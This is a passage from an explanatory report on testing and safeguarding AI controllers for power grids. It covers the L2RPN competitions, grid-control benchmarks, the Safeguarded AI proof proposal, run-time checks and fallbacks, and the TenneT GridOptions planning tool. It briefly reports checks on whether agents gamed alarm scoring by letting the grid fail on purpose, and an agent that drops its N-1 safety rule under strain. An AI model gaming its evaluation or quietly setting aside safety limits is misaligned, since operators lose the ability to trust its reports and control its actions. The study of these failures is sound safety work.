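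The proofs don't protect against faulty input data, because a wrong demand pattern can still lie inside the certified domain. If a broken meter reports 900 MW when customers are drawing 950 MW, the network's answer respects all the limits of a grid with 900 MW of demand, and the slack plant has to supply the other 50 MW. If the reading falls outside the domain, the certificate doesn't apply, but software can detect this by comparing each reading with the certified range. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) measures how sensitive a network can be to such errors, using optimisation to find the inputs on which a leading model of AC power flow errs most and the smallest changes to an ordinary input that push its outputs past chosen thresholds. Operators could use a similar search to learn which meters matter most, but it doesn't limit the damage a bad reading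 can do.

Rounding leaves a small gap in the proof. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but the network in service rounds every result. Very close to a limit, rounding can decide whether a counterexample counts as one, so Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules in 2026. They fixed the software version and the type of processor for that year's contest, which makes the verdicts repeatable but does not settle which of them are right. An engineer can allow for rounding by certifying against a limit slightly stricter than the real one. This also works for small meter errors, but it becomes expensive when the uncertainty is large.

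## Testing grid-control agents in simulation

A certified bound covers a neural network's answers for a single moment, but running a grid requires decisions every few minutes for weeks. Lines fail and the weather changes during that time, and each decision changes the options for the next. Nobody can yet prove much about how a learned program will behave over such a long sequence, so researchers test these programs, called agents, on simulated grids.

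Most of the agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The main simulator for testing them is Grid2Op, which is open source. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, developed it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which began in 2019.

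### What the agent sees and does

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe the 2020 competition, in which an agent ran a grid for a simulated week in 2,016 steps of five minutes. At each step the agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every node, and how long each failed line has been out. It can then do nothing or take one of three kinds of action:

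- It can switch a line in or out.
- It can split a substation. A substation has two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, plants and customers connect. Moving some connections to the second bar turns the substation into two separate nodes, and current that used to pass through has to take another route.
- It can redispatch plants, which means changing their planned output. This costs money, whereas switching is almost free.

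Splitting substations greatly increases the number of possible actions. A substation with seven connections, each on either of two bars, has 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Swapping the two bars changes nothing, so only 64 are distinct, and one of those is the starting position, which leaves 63 alternatives. A substation with 17 connections has 65,535 alternatives. Agents in the 2020 competition could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and adjust 40 continuous settings for plant output.

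Before taking an action, an agent may simulate it on the current state of the grid, as a human operator would, but it cannot see future demand or failures. All the top ten teams on both tracks of the competition did this. Even the teams with learned agents simulated the best few proposals before choosing one, so their systems already included a simple run-time check (a separate test of each action before it takes effect).

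The simulator then solves the alternating-current equations for the new state. It disconnects any line that stays overloaded for too long, typically about 15 minutes. The agent can change only one substation per step and must wait hours before reconnecting a failed line. The episode ends as soon as any customer demand goes unmet.

The organisers convert each week's operating cost to a score on a fixed scale. An immediate blackout scores −100, matching an agent that never acts scores 0, and completing the week scores 80. The last 20 points are for cutting operating costs further, and no team won any of them. The final score is the average over 24 test weeks, two from each month. A score of 60 could therefore come from an agent that completes 18 weeks and scores 0 in the other six, or from one that gets most of the way through every week but finishes none.

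### Weather, outages and an opponent

A program generates the demand, wind and solar output for each week, and the organisers keep the test weeks hidden. On the 2020 "adaptability" track, they also changed the energy mix. Teams trained their agents on mixes with 10% to 30% renewables, and the organisers tested them on four mixes not used in training. The highest, at 32%, was slightly above the training range. Planned maintenance takes lines out of service on a schedule available to the agent.

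A program called the "opponent" simulates unplanned failures by disconnecting lines. On the 2020 "robustness" track, it attacked one of the same ten lines about once a day, for four hours each time. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) explains that the designers wanted the attacks to be dangerous but also spread fairly evenly over the ten lines, so that they would be realistic and hard to predict. The opponent therefore follows a fixed policy that is probably not the most damaging one. Surviving its attacks is also a much weaker standard than the N-1 criterion, which is not limited to ten lines.

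The opponent still made a large difference. An agent from an earlier 2020 competition, which had no opponent, scored 58.21 without the opponent and 19.10 with it. The later winner, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71.21 without it and 61.05 with it. This is distribution shift, caused by only one line failure a day on an otherwise unchanged grid.

### What the early winners could not do

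The 2019 competition used a small grid with 20 lines. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winning agent learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement. The much harder 2020 edition attracted over 300 participants. A team with no background in power systems, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, won both tracks, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The organisers' rule-based program scored about 25 on the robustness track.

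Learning helped, but less than these numbers suggest. The runner-up on the adaptability track scored 49.32 without machine learning, by simulating a shortlist of 200 switching actions. On the robustness track, the runner-up, from Huawei, started with a rule-based agent that scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate that agent scored 40, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to nearly 50.

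On the robustness track, there were nine weeks out of 24 that no agent completed. Almost all of them were in winter, when demand is high. Marot and colleagues later judged that four looked difficult but possible with switching alone, three would also have needed changes in plant output, and two were nearly impossible without measures that the competition did not allow, such as disconnecting some customers. On the adaptability track, all seven weeks that no agent completed had one of the two highest shares of renewables. Three of these began with so many overloads that probably no agent could have completed them.

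The best agent, Baidu's, performed unevenly during one simulated week in December. At 6 a.m. the opponent disconnected a very-high-voltage line that supplied much of one area, and demand kept rising until 10. Baidu's agent was the only one to survive. It took 20 actions in four hours, some in coordinated sequences of three to five, which Marot and colleagues consider beyond what human operators can work out today. That performance would have given an operator good reason to trust the agent, but soon afterwards it failed under a new attack that the researchers think a human could most probably have handled.

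### Warning the operator before a failure

An agent that fails in a third of difficult weeks might still be useful if it warned of the failure beforehand. The 2021 edition therefore let agents send alarms that named one of three regions of the grid (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). The alarm score made up 30% of the total score and the operating score 70%.

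An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. A later alarm leaves an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one is too vague. The ideal lead time is 35 minutes. A week without a failure scores 100, and a failure without a valid alarm scores −200. For a failure with a valid alarm L minutes ahead, the printed formula is 100 × (1 − |35 − L|/25) × F, where F is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. The published scores fit a more lenient version in which the fraction |35 − L|/25 is squared. For example, an alarm 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong region scored 42.7, whereas the printed formula gives about 27.

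False alarms use up an "attention budget", which represents the operator's patience, but carry no direct penalty. The budget holds at most 3 units and recovers by 1.5 units a day. Each alarm uses 1 unit, so the budget takes 16 hours to recover from a needless one. An agent with less than 1 unit left cannot send an alarm.

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of eight. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the alarm came only ten minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had hit a high-voltage line. In the other, it came 75 minutes before, which was too early. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region. Guessing among three regions would have got three right on average, but nine alarms are too few to conclude much.

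The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or around 80 over the roughly 132 days that its grid stayed up, to warn of five failures. Some of the other alarms probably marked real difficulties that the agent then resolved, but an operator would have had to look into all of them. The base-rate problem in fire detection also applies here, because failures are rare even for an agent that fails relatively often.

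A further experiment shows why the share of failures with a warning is a poor measure on its own. Marot and colleagues attached a simple alarm rule to an agent that never acts and to an expert agent that does. Both agents failed in all 24 month-long scenarios, and the rule gave a valid warning in 14 of the passive agent's failures and 10 of the expert agent's. After they added a simulation of possible line losses, the figures rose to 21 and 13. A passive agent's failures are easier to predict because it does nothing to prevent them, whereas an agent that solves more of the ordinary problems is left with more unusual failures, which are harder to warn of.

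No human took part in the competition. An attention budget stood in for the operator, and the episode ended at the failure even after a perfectly timed alarm. It measured whether agents can predict their own failures, but it couldn't show whether a person could take over in 35 minutes and prevent one.

### Larger grids and several agents

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) noted that even the best agents failed in over 30% of L2RPN test scenarios. Teams built those agents for the competition and could spend weeks tuning them. Two newer benchmarks test standard learning algorithms under common rules. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) lets a single agent control the whole grid. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the grid among several agents, since real grids have several control zones. Both measure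 survival, the average share of an episode that passes before the grid collapses.

| Benchmark and task | Substations | Best survival, learned agents |
|---|---|---|
| RL2Grid, switching | 14 | 0.99 |
| RL2Grid, switching, with opponent | 36 | 0.29 |
| RL2Grid, switching, maintenance only | 118 | 0.19 |
| MARL2GRID-TR, switching | 14 | 0.79 |
| MARL2GRID-TR, switching | 118 | near 0 |
| MARL2GRID-TR, plant output | 118 | 0.67 |

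On the 14-substation grid, the RL2Grid agent faced no opponent and chose from only 50 actions, which the researchers had selected in advance because they tended to keep the grid running. On the 36-substation grid, a survival of 0.29 means the grid collapsed, on average, less than nine days into a month. Training was limited to 48 hours, and longer runs might have done better, but the gap is too wide for the time limit to be the likely explanation.

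The 0.67 for controlling plant output came from a single agent that saw the whole grid. The best team of agents reached 0.58, and an agent that did nothing reached 0.29. An episode on this grid lasts a week, so even the best result amounts to less than five days of operation. The learned switching agents lasted only a few steps on the same grid, which suggests that their actions made it fail sooner than doing nothing would have.

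Marchesini and colleagues give several reasons for this collapse. Good sequences of switching moves are so rare among tens of thousands of options that random exploration seldom finds them. A move that relieves one zone can overload a distant line, and an agent that sees only its own zone has trouble linking the overload to its own action. Early mistakes are hard to reverse because of the waiting times and because a disconnected line can start a cascade. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) proposes a partial remedy in which regional agents suggest actions and a coordinating agent picks one.

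Rules based on human operators' habits don't always help agents either. In RL2Grid, a rule to leave the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its capacity raised survival on the small grid from 0.74 to 0.99. In MARL2GRID-TR, a similar rule cut survival from about 0.84 during training to about 0.20, apparently because the agents got too little practice at coordinating their moves.

The results were more worrying for safety when RL2Grid and MARL2GRID-TR added explicit limits on overloads and lost demand to the training. This is the standard approach in "safe" reinforcement learning, which penalises the agent whenever it exceeds a limit. In RL2Grid, agents trained this way overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without the limits. In MARL2GRID-TR, the best agent trained this way survived for 19% of an episode, about as long as an agent that did nothing.

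### Robustness and resilience when the data are wrong

The L2RPN opponent changes the grid but leaves the agent's measurements correct, whereas measurements in a real control room may be wrong. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control, therefore uses "perturbation agents", programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the project's test plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* provides for two validation campaigns in simulated environments. For the power grid, AI4REALNET (2026) combines Grid2Op with learned agents, an alarm function and an interface for human operators.

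The tests measure both robustness, which is how well the agent keeps performing during a disturbance, and resilience, which is how well it recovers afterwards. A tester can run the same week twice, with identical weather, demand and outages, and falsify some of the agent's input data in the second run. Let rₜ be the reward at step t in the first run and r′ₜ the reward at the same step in the second. Two measures of the lack of robustness are the sum of rₜ − r′ₜ while the data are false and the share of steps in which the agent chooses a different action. A simple measure of resilience is the time from when the false data stop until r′ₜ is back within, say, 5% of rₜ.

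One agent can be more robust than another but less resilient. Suppose a meter gives false readings for an hour. One agent loses only 10% of its reward, but it splits a substation in response and never restores it, so the loss continues all week. Another loses 30% but recovers within 20 minutes. The first agent is more robust, but the second is more resilient and loses less reward over the week.

Both measures can mislead. A different action isn't necessarily worse, because many switching arrangements work about equally well. If the disturbance causes a blackout, there is no recovery time to measure, and leaving those runs out of the average makes a fragile agent look resilient. The results also depend on which data the tester falsifies, just as L2RPN results depend on which lines the opponent attacks. Random perturbations will usually do less harm than those chosen by an attacker who knows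 the agent.

### From the simulator to a real grid

If an agent completed all 24 test weeks, and those weeks were a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11.7% a week at 95% confidence, or about six failures a year. The organisers in fact chose the weeks to cover a range of difficult problems, so the rate in ordinary weeks may well be lower, but the test cannot show by how much.

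Survival also doesn't measure how close the grid came to failing. An agent can complete a week with the grid in constant breach of the N-1 criterion, as long as the opponent never attacks a line whose loss the grid couldn't survive at that moment. On the 118-substation grid, checking the loss of each of the 186 lines at each of the week's 2,016 steps, much as control-room software does, would take about 375,000 simulations. Both Marchesini papers call for future benchmarks to include N-1 security explicitly.

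Like the OPF proofs, the simulator leaves out the seconds after a fault, including the behaviour of protective relays and of the electronics that connect wind and solar plants. An agent could therefore score well with moves that would destabilise a real grid. The simulator's demand and weather data are synthetic. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer benchmark for scheduling power plants, uses British profiles of demand minus wind and solar, but it covers a single day in half-hour steps and uses the same 118-bus test grid, while real transmission grids can have thousands of buses.

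Some simplifications make the task harder than running a real grid. Losing a small amount of demand at one substation ends the episode, whereas a real operator may disconnect a few customers to save the rest. The simulator also trips overloaded lines on a fixed timer, while real operators work to cool them down first. A failed week in L2RPN is therefore not the same as a regional blackout, and the failure rates cannot be used as estimates for a real grid, where the rate could be higher or lower.

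Competitors also adapt to the test. Teams made more than 2,700 submissions during the practice phase in 2020, and one team that had done well in that phase lost 10 points on the hidden weeks. The other leading teams kept their ranking, which suggests that most had not simply fitted their agents to the practice weeks. But the agents were still fitted to one particular grid. All the teams cut the 70,000 switching actions to a shortlist of at most 1,000, and both leading agents in 2021 reused actions that the 2020 winner had learned. Such a shortlist might be of little use on another network, or on the same one after a new line opens. Marot and colleagues did check whether agents in 2021 cheated by deliberately letting the grid fail at the right moment after an alarm, and found none that did.

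Defenders of simulation reply, with good reason, that dangerous states cannot be tested anywhere else. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that these agents learn by trial and error, which rules out training them on a physical grid. Testing them there is ruled out too, because no operator would disconnect a major line on a winter morning to see how an agent performs. Historical records contain few such mornings and only the actions that people took at the time. In a simulator, every agent can face the same December attack. The organisers do not propose handing over control to an agent because it scores well. Marot and colleagues expect operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future, with agents as assistants.

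The reply justifies using simulation to reject bad agents and find their weak points, which simulation has done well, but it doesn't justify assuming that a good score will carry over to a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues suggest following simulation with "shadow mode", in which the agent receives live data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. This would expose problems that arise with real measurements and real grid sizes. But most days on a well-run grid are uneventful, and when the agent and the operator disagree, engineers can see only the results of the operator's choice. They must return to a simulator to find out what the agent's choice would have done.

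## Mathematical guarantees and run-time checks: the Safeguarded AI proposal

Testing an agent on simulated weeks can reveal its faults but can't prove that it will never cause a blackout. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, David Dalrymple (2025) concludes that AI for power grids should come with mathematical proofs of safety. He published the essay in June 2025, a few weeks after a blackout across Spain and Portugal. At the time, he was running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

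Dalrymple wants more AI on the grid. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants running at part load, and he puts the yearly cost of balancing the British grid at over £3 billion. AI that tracked weather, demand and batteries minute by minute could balance the grid with less waste. But today that spare capacity also absorbs mistakes, so an AI that reduced it would have to make very few.

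### Why Dalrymple does not rely on tests

He first objects that tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. Developers might test a grid controller on equipment failures in many kinds of weather and still miss a transformer overheating during an unexpected heat wave just as clouds cut solar output.

He also thinks that repairs after a failed test tend to create new faults. Suppose a test shows that the AI wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high. Engineers add a rule that forbids shutdowns when demand is above a certain level, and the rule then blocks an emergency shutdown that the plant needs.

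Finally, Dalrymple argues that tests describe past behaviour and give no quantitative guarantee about the future. This is slightly overstated, because the rule of three does give such a guarantee when future conditions are like those in the test. But his examples, such as a cyberattack that disables several substations at once, involve different conditions.

### One action, from model to proof

Dalrymple's alternative has several parts, illustrated here with an invented example. A control area has three gas plants of 300 MW each, a 200 MW battery and a wind farm. An AI system proposes to shut down one gas plant for the next half-hour to save fuel.

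- **The world model** is a mathematical description of the grid and of what might happen to it. Here it puts demand between 940 and 1,000 MW and wind output between 250 and 400 MW, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that either leaves its range.
- **The safety specification** sets out what must not happen. Here, the chance that spare capacity falls below 50 MW during the half-hour must be at most 1 in 10,000.
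- **The proof** connects the two. In the worst permitted case, demand is 1,000 MW and wind 250 MW, which leaves 750 MW to find. Two gas plants and the battery can supply 800 MW, so 50 MW remains. The specification can fail only if demand or wind leaves its range, and the model limits the chance of that to 1 in 10,000.
- **The proof checker** is a separate program that goes through the proof step by step. If the AI had proposed to shut two plants, the available 500 MW would not have covered 750 MW, and the checker would have rejected any supposed proof.
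- **Monitoring in use** compares incoming measurements with the model. If wind output drops to 240 MW, the guarantee no longer applies and a more cautious backup has to take over.

Real proofs would be far longer, and AI would have to search for them. Nobody would need to trust that AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a checker simple enough for people to verify by hand. The most capable general AI models would also help write the world model and the specification, which human experts would then audit. In the main version of the plan, the proof covers a whole trained controller before anyone installs it. A variant certifies each action during operation.

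The strength of such a guarantee depends on its time unit. Dalrymple points to nuclear power, where rules often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the bound in the example would allow up to 1.75 shortfalls a year on average. A bound of about 1 in 175 million per half-hour would match the nuclear figure.

### How ARIA changed course

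Electricity suited the original plan well. Dalrymple wanted applications where scientists understand the physics, AI can be compared with existing controllers, and doubts about its reliability prevent its use. He listed real-time power dispatch as a candidate. By April 2025 ARIA was funding nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

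One Oxford team worked on electricity grids from February 2025 to May 2026. Its project, described in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, dealt with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect, too many for one central program to dispatch. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs and mentions no safety proof for either. One is a learning method that coordinates many such devices within network limits. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping their own power use.

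In November 2025 ARIA stopped its search for a team to do the programme's machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could finish. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects instead.

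Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become an adviser. In the revised programme document, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. She keeps energy on the list of later applications, but ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. The closest the new plans come to grid work is Dalrymple's idea of a firewall with a proof of correctness, for equipment that once communicated over dedicated wires and now uses the internet. The firewall would help keep attackers out of a grid but would not prevent bad dispatch decisions.

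The programme doesn't appear to have produced a mathematically verified controller for a transmission grid, and it has not scheduled one. Ammann writes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible. She suggests training a second mathematical object, called a certificate, that is hard to find but easy to check.

### Testing each action before it takes effect

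A more modest design uses a run-time check to test each action the AI proposes before it reaches the grid, without proving anything about the AI itself. The check runs a conventional power-flow calculation, which works out the flow on every line from the plants' output and the demand, then repeats the calculation for the loss of each component. If the proposed action fails the check, a conventional controller acts instead.

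Suppose a city draws 180 MW from a distant power plant over three parallel lines. Line A offers half as much resistance to the flow as B or C, so it carries 90 MW, twice as much as either. Its limit is 80 MW. An agent proposes to switch off line A, which costs nothing. The alternative is to generate 60 MW more at a more expensive plant in the city and 60 MW less at the distant one.

| Line and limit | Now | A switched out | A switched out, then B fails | City plant up 60 MW | City plant up 60 MW, then B fails |
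|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 80 MW | 90 | – | – | 60 | 80 |
| B, 100 MW | 45 | 90 | – | 30 | – |
| C, 100 MW | 45 | 90 | 180 | 30 | 40 |

With all remaining lines working, the agent's move removes the overload, and nothing else exceeds its limit. But if line B then fails, line C has to carry 180 MW and trips, and the city loses its supply from the distant plant. The check therefore rejects the move, and the conventional controller increases the city plant's output instead. After that, losing line B or C puts line A exactly at its limit, and losing A leaves B and C carrying 60 MW each.

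Published agents differ in what they do when no action passes the safety check. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes an agent that simulates its ten highest-ranked switching actions with every line in service and after single line failures. It leaves out one line, because earlier work found that its loss always starts a cascade. If all ten actions lead to an overload after some failure, the agent drops the N-1 criterion and picks the action with the lowest loading on the intact grid. In the example, an agent that could only switch lines would switch out line A, which a strict check blocks. There is a case for this, since line A would soon trip from the overload anyway. But an operator who hears that the agent "uses N-1" should know that it can set the rule aside when the grid is under most strain.

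Another option is to restrict the agent's available actions in advance. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* allows only switching actions after which no single failure causes an automatic blackout. This saves time during operation, but the condition is weaker than requiring every line to stay within its limit.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) uses large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to plan grid actions, and does most of its checking after trying them. It runs each plan on a simulated copy of the grid, looks for new violations and undoes the plan if the grid's condition has not improved. Undoing a plan works well in a simulation, but on the real grid, reconnecting line A after the city has lost power would not restore the supply straight away. The whole cycle therefore has to finish before operators switch anything on the real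 grid.

### A fallback that can still rescue the grid

A fallback must also be able to recover from whatever state the AI leaves the system in. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a microgrid, a small local power grid that can run on its own. A neural network controls the voltage, and the fallback is a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts frequency and voltage in proportion to changes in power.

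The proof relies on a barrier certificate, a function h of the grid's state. It is negative in every unsafe state, and h cannot fall from a positive value to a negative one while the droop controller is running. This fallback can therefore keep the grid safe if it takes over while h is positive. Before each step, a switching program estimates what h will be at the end of the step under the neural network's control, and subtracts the largest possible error of that estimate. If the result is zero or less, the droop controller takes over. With a possible error of 0.02, for example, the neural network stays in control if the estimate is 0.05, but the droop controller takes over if it is 0.015. The program also switches to the droop controller if any quantity might leave its normal range within the step, because the error limit is valid only inside that range.

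A microgrid that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe whatever the neural network does. In a real-time simulator that the power industry uses, Damare and colleagues found that the microgrids stayed safe even when the neural network was attacked. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it still holds after engineers retrain it, unlike the certified bounds on dispatch networks. But the microgrids had at most three energy sources, and the result assumes that the equations describe the microgrids correctly.

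### A run-time check on a 140-bus grid

In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) tested a run-time check on a much larger simulated network, a 140-bus model of the grid in the north-eastern United States and neighbouring parts of Canada. After a disturbance, the AI adjusts 48 power plants to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz and restore the planned flows between regions. Conventional software, called automatic generation control, does this job today and serves as the fallback. The AI makes a decision every tenth of a second, so a person could at best be on the loop.

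The check has two stages. A line check takes about 2 milliseconds to estimate the new flow on every line and compare it with emergency limits. A frequency check then treats all the generators as one large spinning machine. If power suddenly falls short by a share ΔP of generating capacity, the frequency f begins to drop at f·ΔP/(2H), where H is the energy stored in the spinning machines, expressed in seconds. With H at 3 seconds, a 5% shortfall gives a drop of 0.5 hertz per second, the fastest the check allows. The check also rejects any action that would bring the frequency to 59.4 hertz within one second, because relays start to disconnect customers at that level.

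In simulation, the AI reduced the accumulated control error, which combines deviations in frequency and in flows between regions, by over 99% compared with automatic generation control. The whole cycle of proposing and checking took about 10 milliseconds. The lowest frequency was 59.4 hertz.

These results are less reassuring than they look. A minimum of 59.4 hertz leaves no margin above the level at which customers lose power. The AI can also change plant output by up to 300 MW in a tenth of a second, while a large steam plant needs minutes. Some of the 99% improvement may therefore come from plants that respond impossibly fast. Shamseldein reports that the check approved virtually all proposals once he had smoothed the AI's output, which is a good sign for the AI but means that the fallback was rarely used.

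The check also misses some risks. Neither stage calculates what would happen if a line then failed. Shamseldein acknowledges that treating all generators as one machine hides oscillations in which the generators of one region swing against those of another. The check looks only one second ahead, so it would miss a fall from 60 hertz to 59.4 at just under 0.5 hertz per second, which takes about 1.2 seconds. Repeating the check at every step would catch this, but with less time left to act. Shamseldein writes that, in simulation, the fallback limits the worst case to normal industry performance, but unlike Damare and colleagues, he does not prove that it can recover from every state in which it might have to take over.

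### What critics say about the proofs

Most objections concern the gap between the model and the grid. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the family of proposals that includes Safeguarded AI, and it quotes Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software and not the landing. Dalrymple accepts the general point, since he promises safety only where conditions match the model.

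The defenders reply that a model can be true without being precise. A model that puts wind output between 250 and 400 MW doesn't have to predict the wind, and monitoring shows when the range no longer holds. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because narrow ranges need evidence. By the rule of three, confirming from weather records alone that demand and wind leave their ranges less than once in 175 million half-hours would take 30,000 years of data. The engineer could avoid the statistics by assuming that the wind may stop completely, but such a wide range costs money. Two gas plants and the battery can't cover 1,000 MW without wind, so the third plant has to stay on, and the saving that justified the AI disappears. A proof moves much of the testing from the controller to the model, which experts can at least inspect.

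Other critics doubt that anyone can write down what "safe" means. Dietterich commented online that safety in an open world cannot be proved because nobody can fully quantify what they do not know. *In response to critiques* answers that a specification only has to name the states to avoid, and that the approach suits power grids better than chatbots. Grid operators already have written limits on voltage, line flow and frequency.

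A plausible specification can still be inadequate. Dalrymple's 2024 document gives the example of a specification that limits the chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. A controller that never acts satisfies this, even if the grid collapses. It needs to be paired with a second specification that requires the controller to do its job, and Dalrymple's plan does include specifications of task success.

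Checks and fallbacks can also fail together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns that one fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission for an action and the fallback, and recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately. In the three-line example, a meter that showed 120 MW of demand instead of 180 would give the agent, the N-1 calculation and the conventional controller the same wrong figure, so using a separate meter for the check would help more than improving the calculation.

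Full checks can also take too long. On the 118-bus test grid, which has 186 lines, fully checking ten proposals takes 1,870 power-flow calculations. That is manageable when decisions come every five minutes, but not when they come every tenth of a second, so Shamseldein uses approximations. Critics also expect proofs to hold only for short periods. In response, defenders point to designs like the one Damare and colleagues built, in which each check only has to show that the fallback can still take over at the next step.

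### Could testing and redundancy be enough?

Grid engineers have long worked with equipment that nobody has proved safe. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes how regional planners simulate the loss of one component, the operators' adjustments and then the loss of another component, while alarms, relays and reserves handle problems the planners missed. It argues that AI should fit into these practices and that explicit calculation should still enforce the hard limits.

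Some engineers would treat the AI as one more component that may fail. An operator could run it in shadow mode, then let it control 50 MW, then 200 MW. If the grid holds enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of a 1,000 MW plant, a 200 MW mistake is smaller than an event it can already handle. This approach needs only existing mathematics, and the National Academies lean toward a similar one with their scenario tests and backups of a different kind.

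The argument is convincing for a single small system but much weaker if twenty operators install the same model, because one unusual morning could produce twenty 200 MW mistakes at once, totalling four times the reserve. The argument also depends on the reserve staying as large as it is now, and Dalrymple's main economic reason for putting AI on the grid is to operate with a smaller reserve.

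## AI that advises and AI that acts: the TenneT and Swissgrid control rooms

Two European grid operators already use AI in their control rooms without a mathematical proof that it is safe. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions that proposes ways to reroute power the next day. An operator decides whether to adopt one. On the Swiss high-voltage grid, Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot sends power plants orders to produce more or less when Swiss production and consumption don't match, and the operators regularly check its results.

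### How GridOptions builds a plan for the next day

TenneT uses GridOptions in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where capacity is short. Land there is relatively cheap, so many developers want to connect solar parks, and the operators face unfamiliar flow patterns. Every evening they use forecasts to check whether any line would overload the next day, either with everything in service or after a single failure. If so, they can pay power plants to change their output or split substations at almost no cost, as the agents in the L2RPN competitions do.

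The hard part is choosing which substations to split, how and when. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a first version that covers nine substations and splits at most three at a time. That gives 129 combinations of substations to split, and there are several ways to divide each substation's lines between its two halves. With ten ways per substation (an invented figure), there would be nearly 88,000 layouts to check for every hour of the day and every possible failure.

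The tool narrows these down in five steps:

1. It discards layouts in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. For the rest, it calculates the flow on every line in every hour, with everything in service and after each failure. It uses the simplified DC equations because they are fast.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits and prefers those that do so for many hours in a row. It picks the longest-lasting layout first, then looks for the hour with the fewest picks and fills that gap. The developers call this "Tetris selection".
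3. It joins the remaining layouts into plans for the whole day.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they switch and keeps a few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. The commercial program that TenneT's operators already use recalculates each plan with the full AC equations, again including the failures.

Much of the variety comes from how the tool joins layouts into plans. Suppose the day has only two halves and two layouts are left, A (the present one) and B. The most heavily loaded line would reach 80% of its limit in the morning and 98% in the afternoon under A, or 92% and 75% under B. The tool adds up the loadings, plus s points for each change of layout, and prefers the plan with the lower total. Keeping A all day totals 80 + 98 = 178 points. Changing to B at noon totals 80 + 75 + s, which is lower if s is below 23.

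There is no correct value for s, because it depends on how much trouble an operator will accept to relieve a line. The tool therefore draws many sets of weights at random and keeps the best plans for each. It also adds every layout that would work unchanged all day. In the example, this adds the plan of using B from the morning on, although that plan never scores best. The real tool weighs five things: loading with everything in service, loading after a failure, how often the layout changes, how many substations are split, and how much switching each change needs.

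The operator sees a table with a row for each plan, showing the highest loading in each hour, marked in yellow or red above certain thresholds. The default plan splits nothing, and operators prefer it when it works. They can open a list of the line loadings that would follow each possible failure, and a drawing that shows which switches to change. The tool cannot operate any switch. An operator who adopts a plan gives the switching instructions by telephone.

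### What the plans achieve, and how much of the tool is machine learning

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. A line that would have reached 115% of its limit would then reach 92–104%, so the overload might disappear or only shrink. On one example day, under the default plan, there were many hours in which a failure would have overloaded lines. Switching two substations in the morning removed the overload in all but one of those hours.

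This evidence is encouraging but thin. The loadings are calculated from forecasts, and the paper does not report how many days the 10–20% figure is based on. It reports a clear improvement over the plans operators usually consider but does not include the comparison, and it leaves a study of many congested days to a later article. The developers recommend checking plans afterwards against real measurements, since next-day forecasts are usually flawed.

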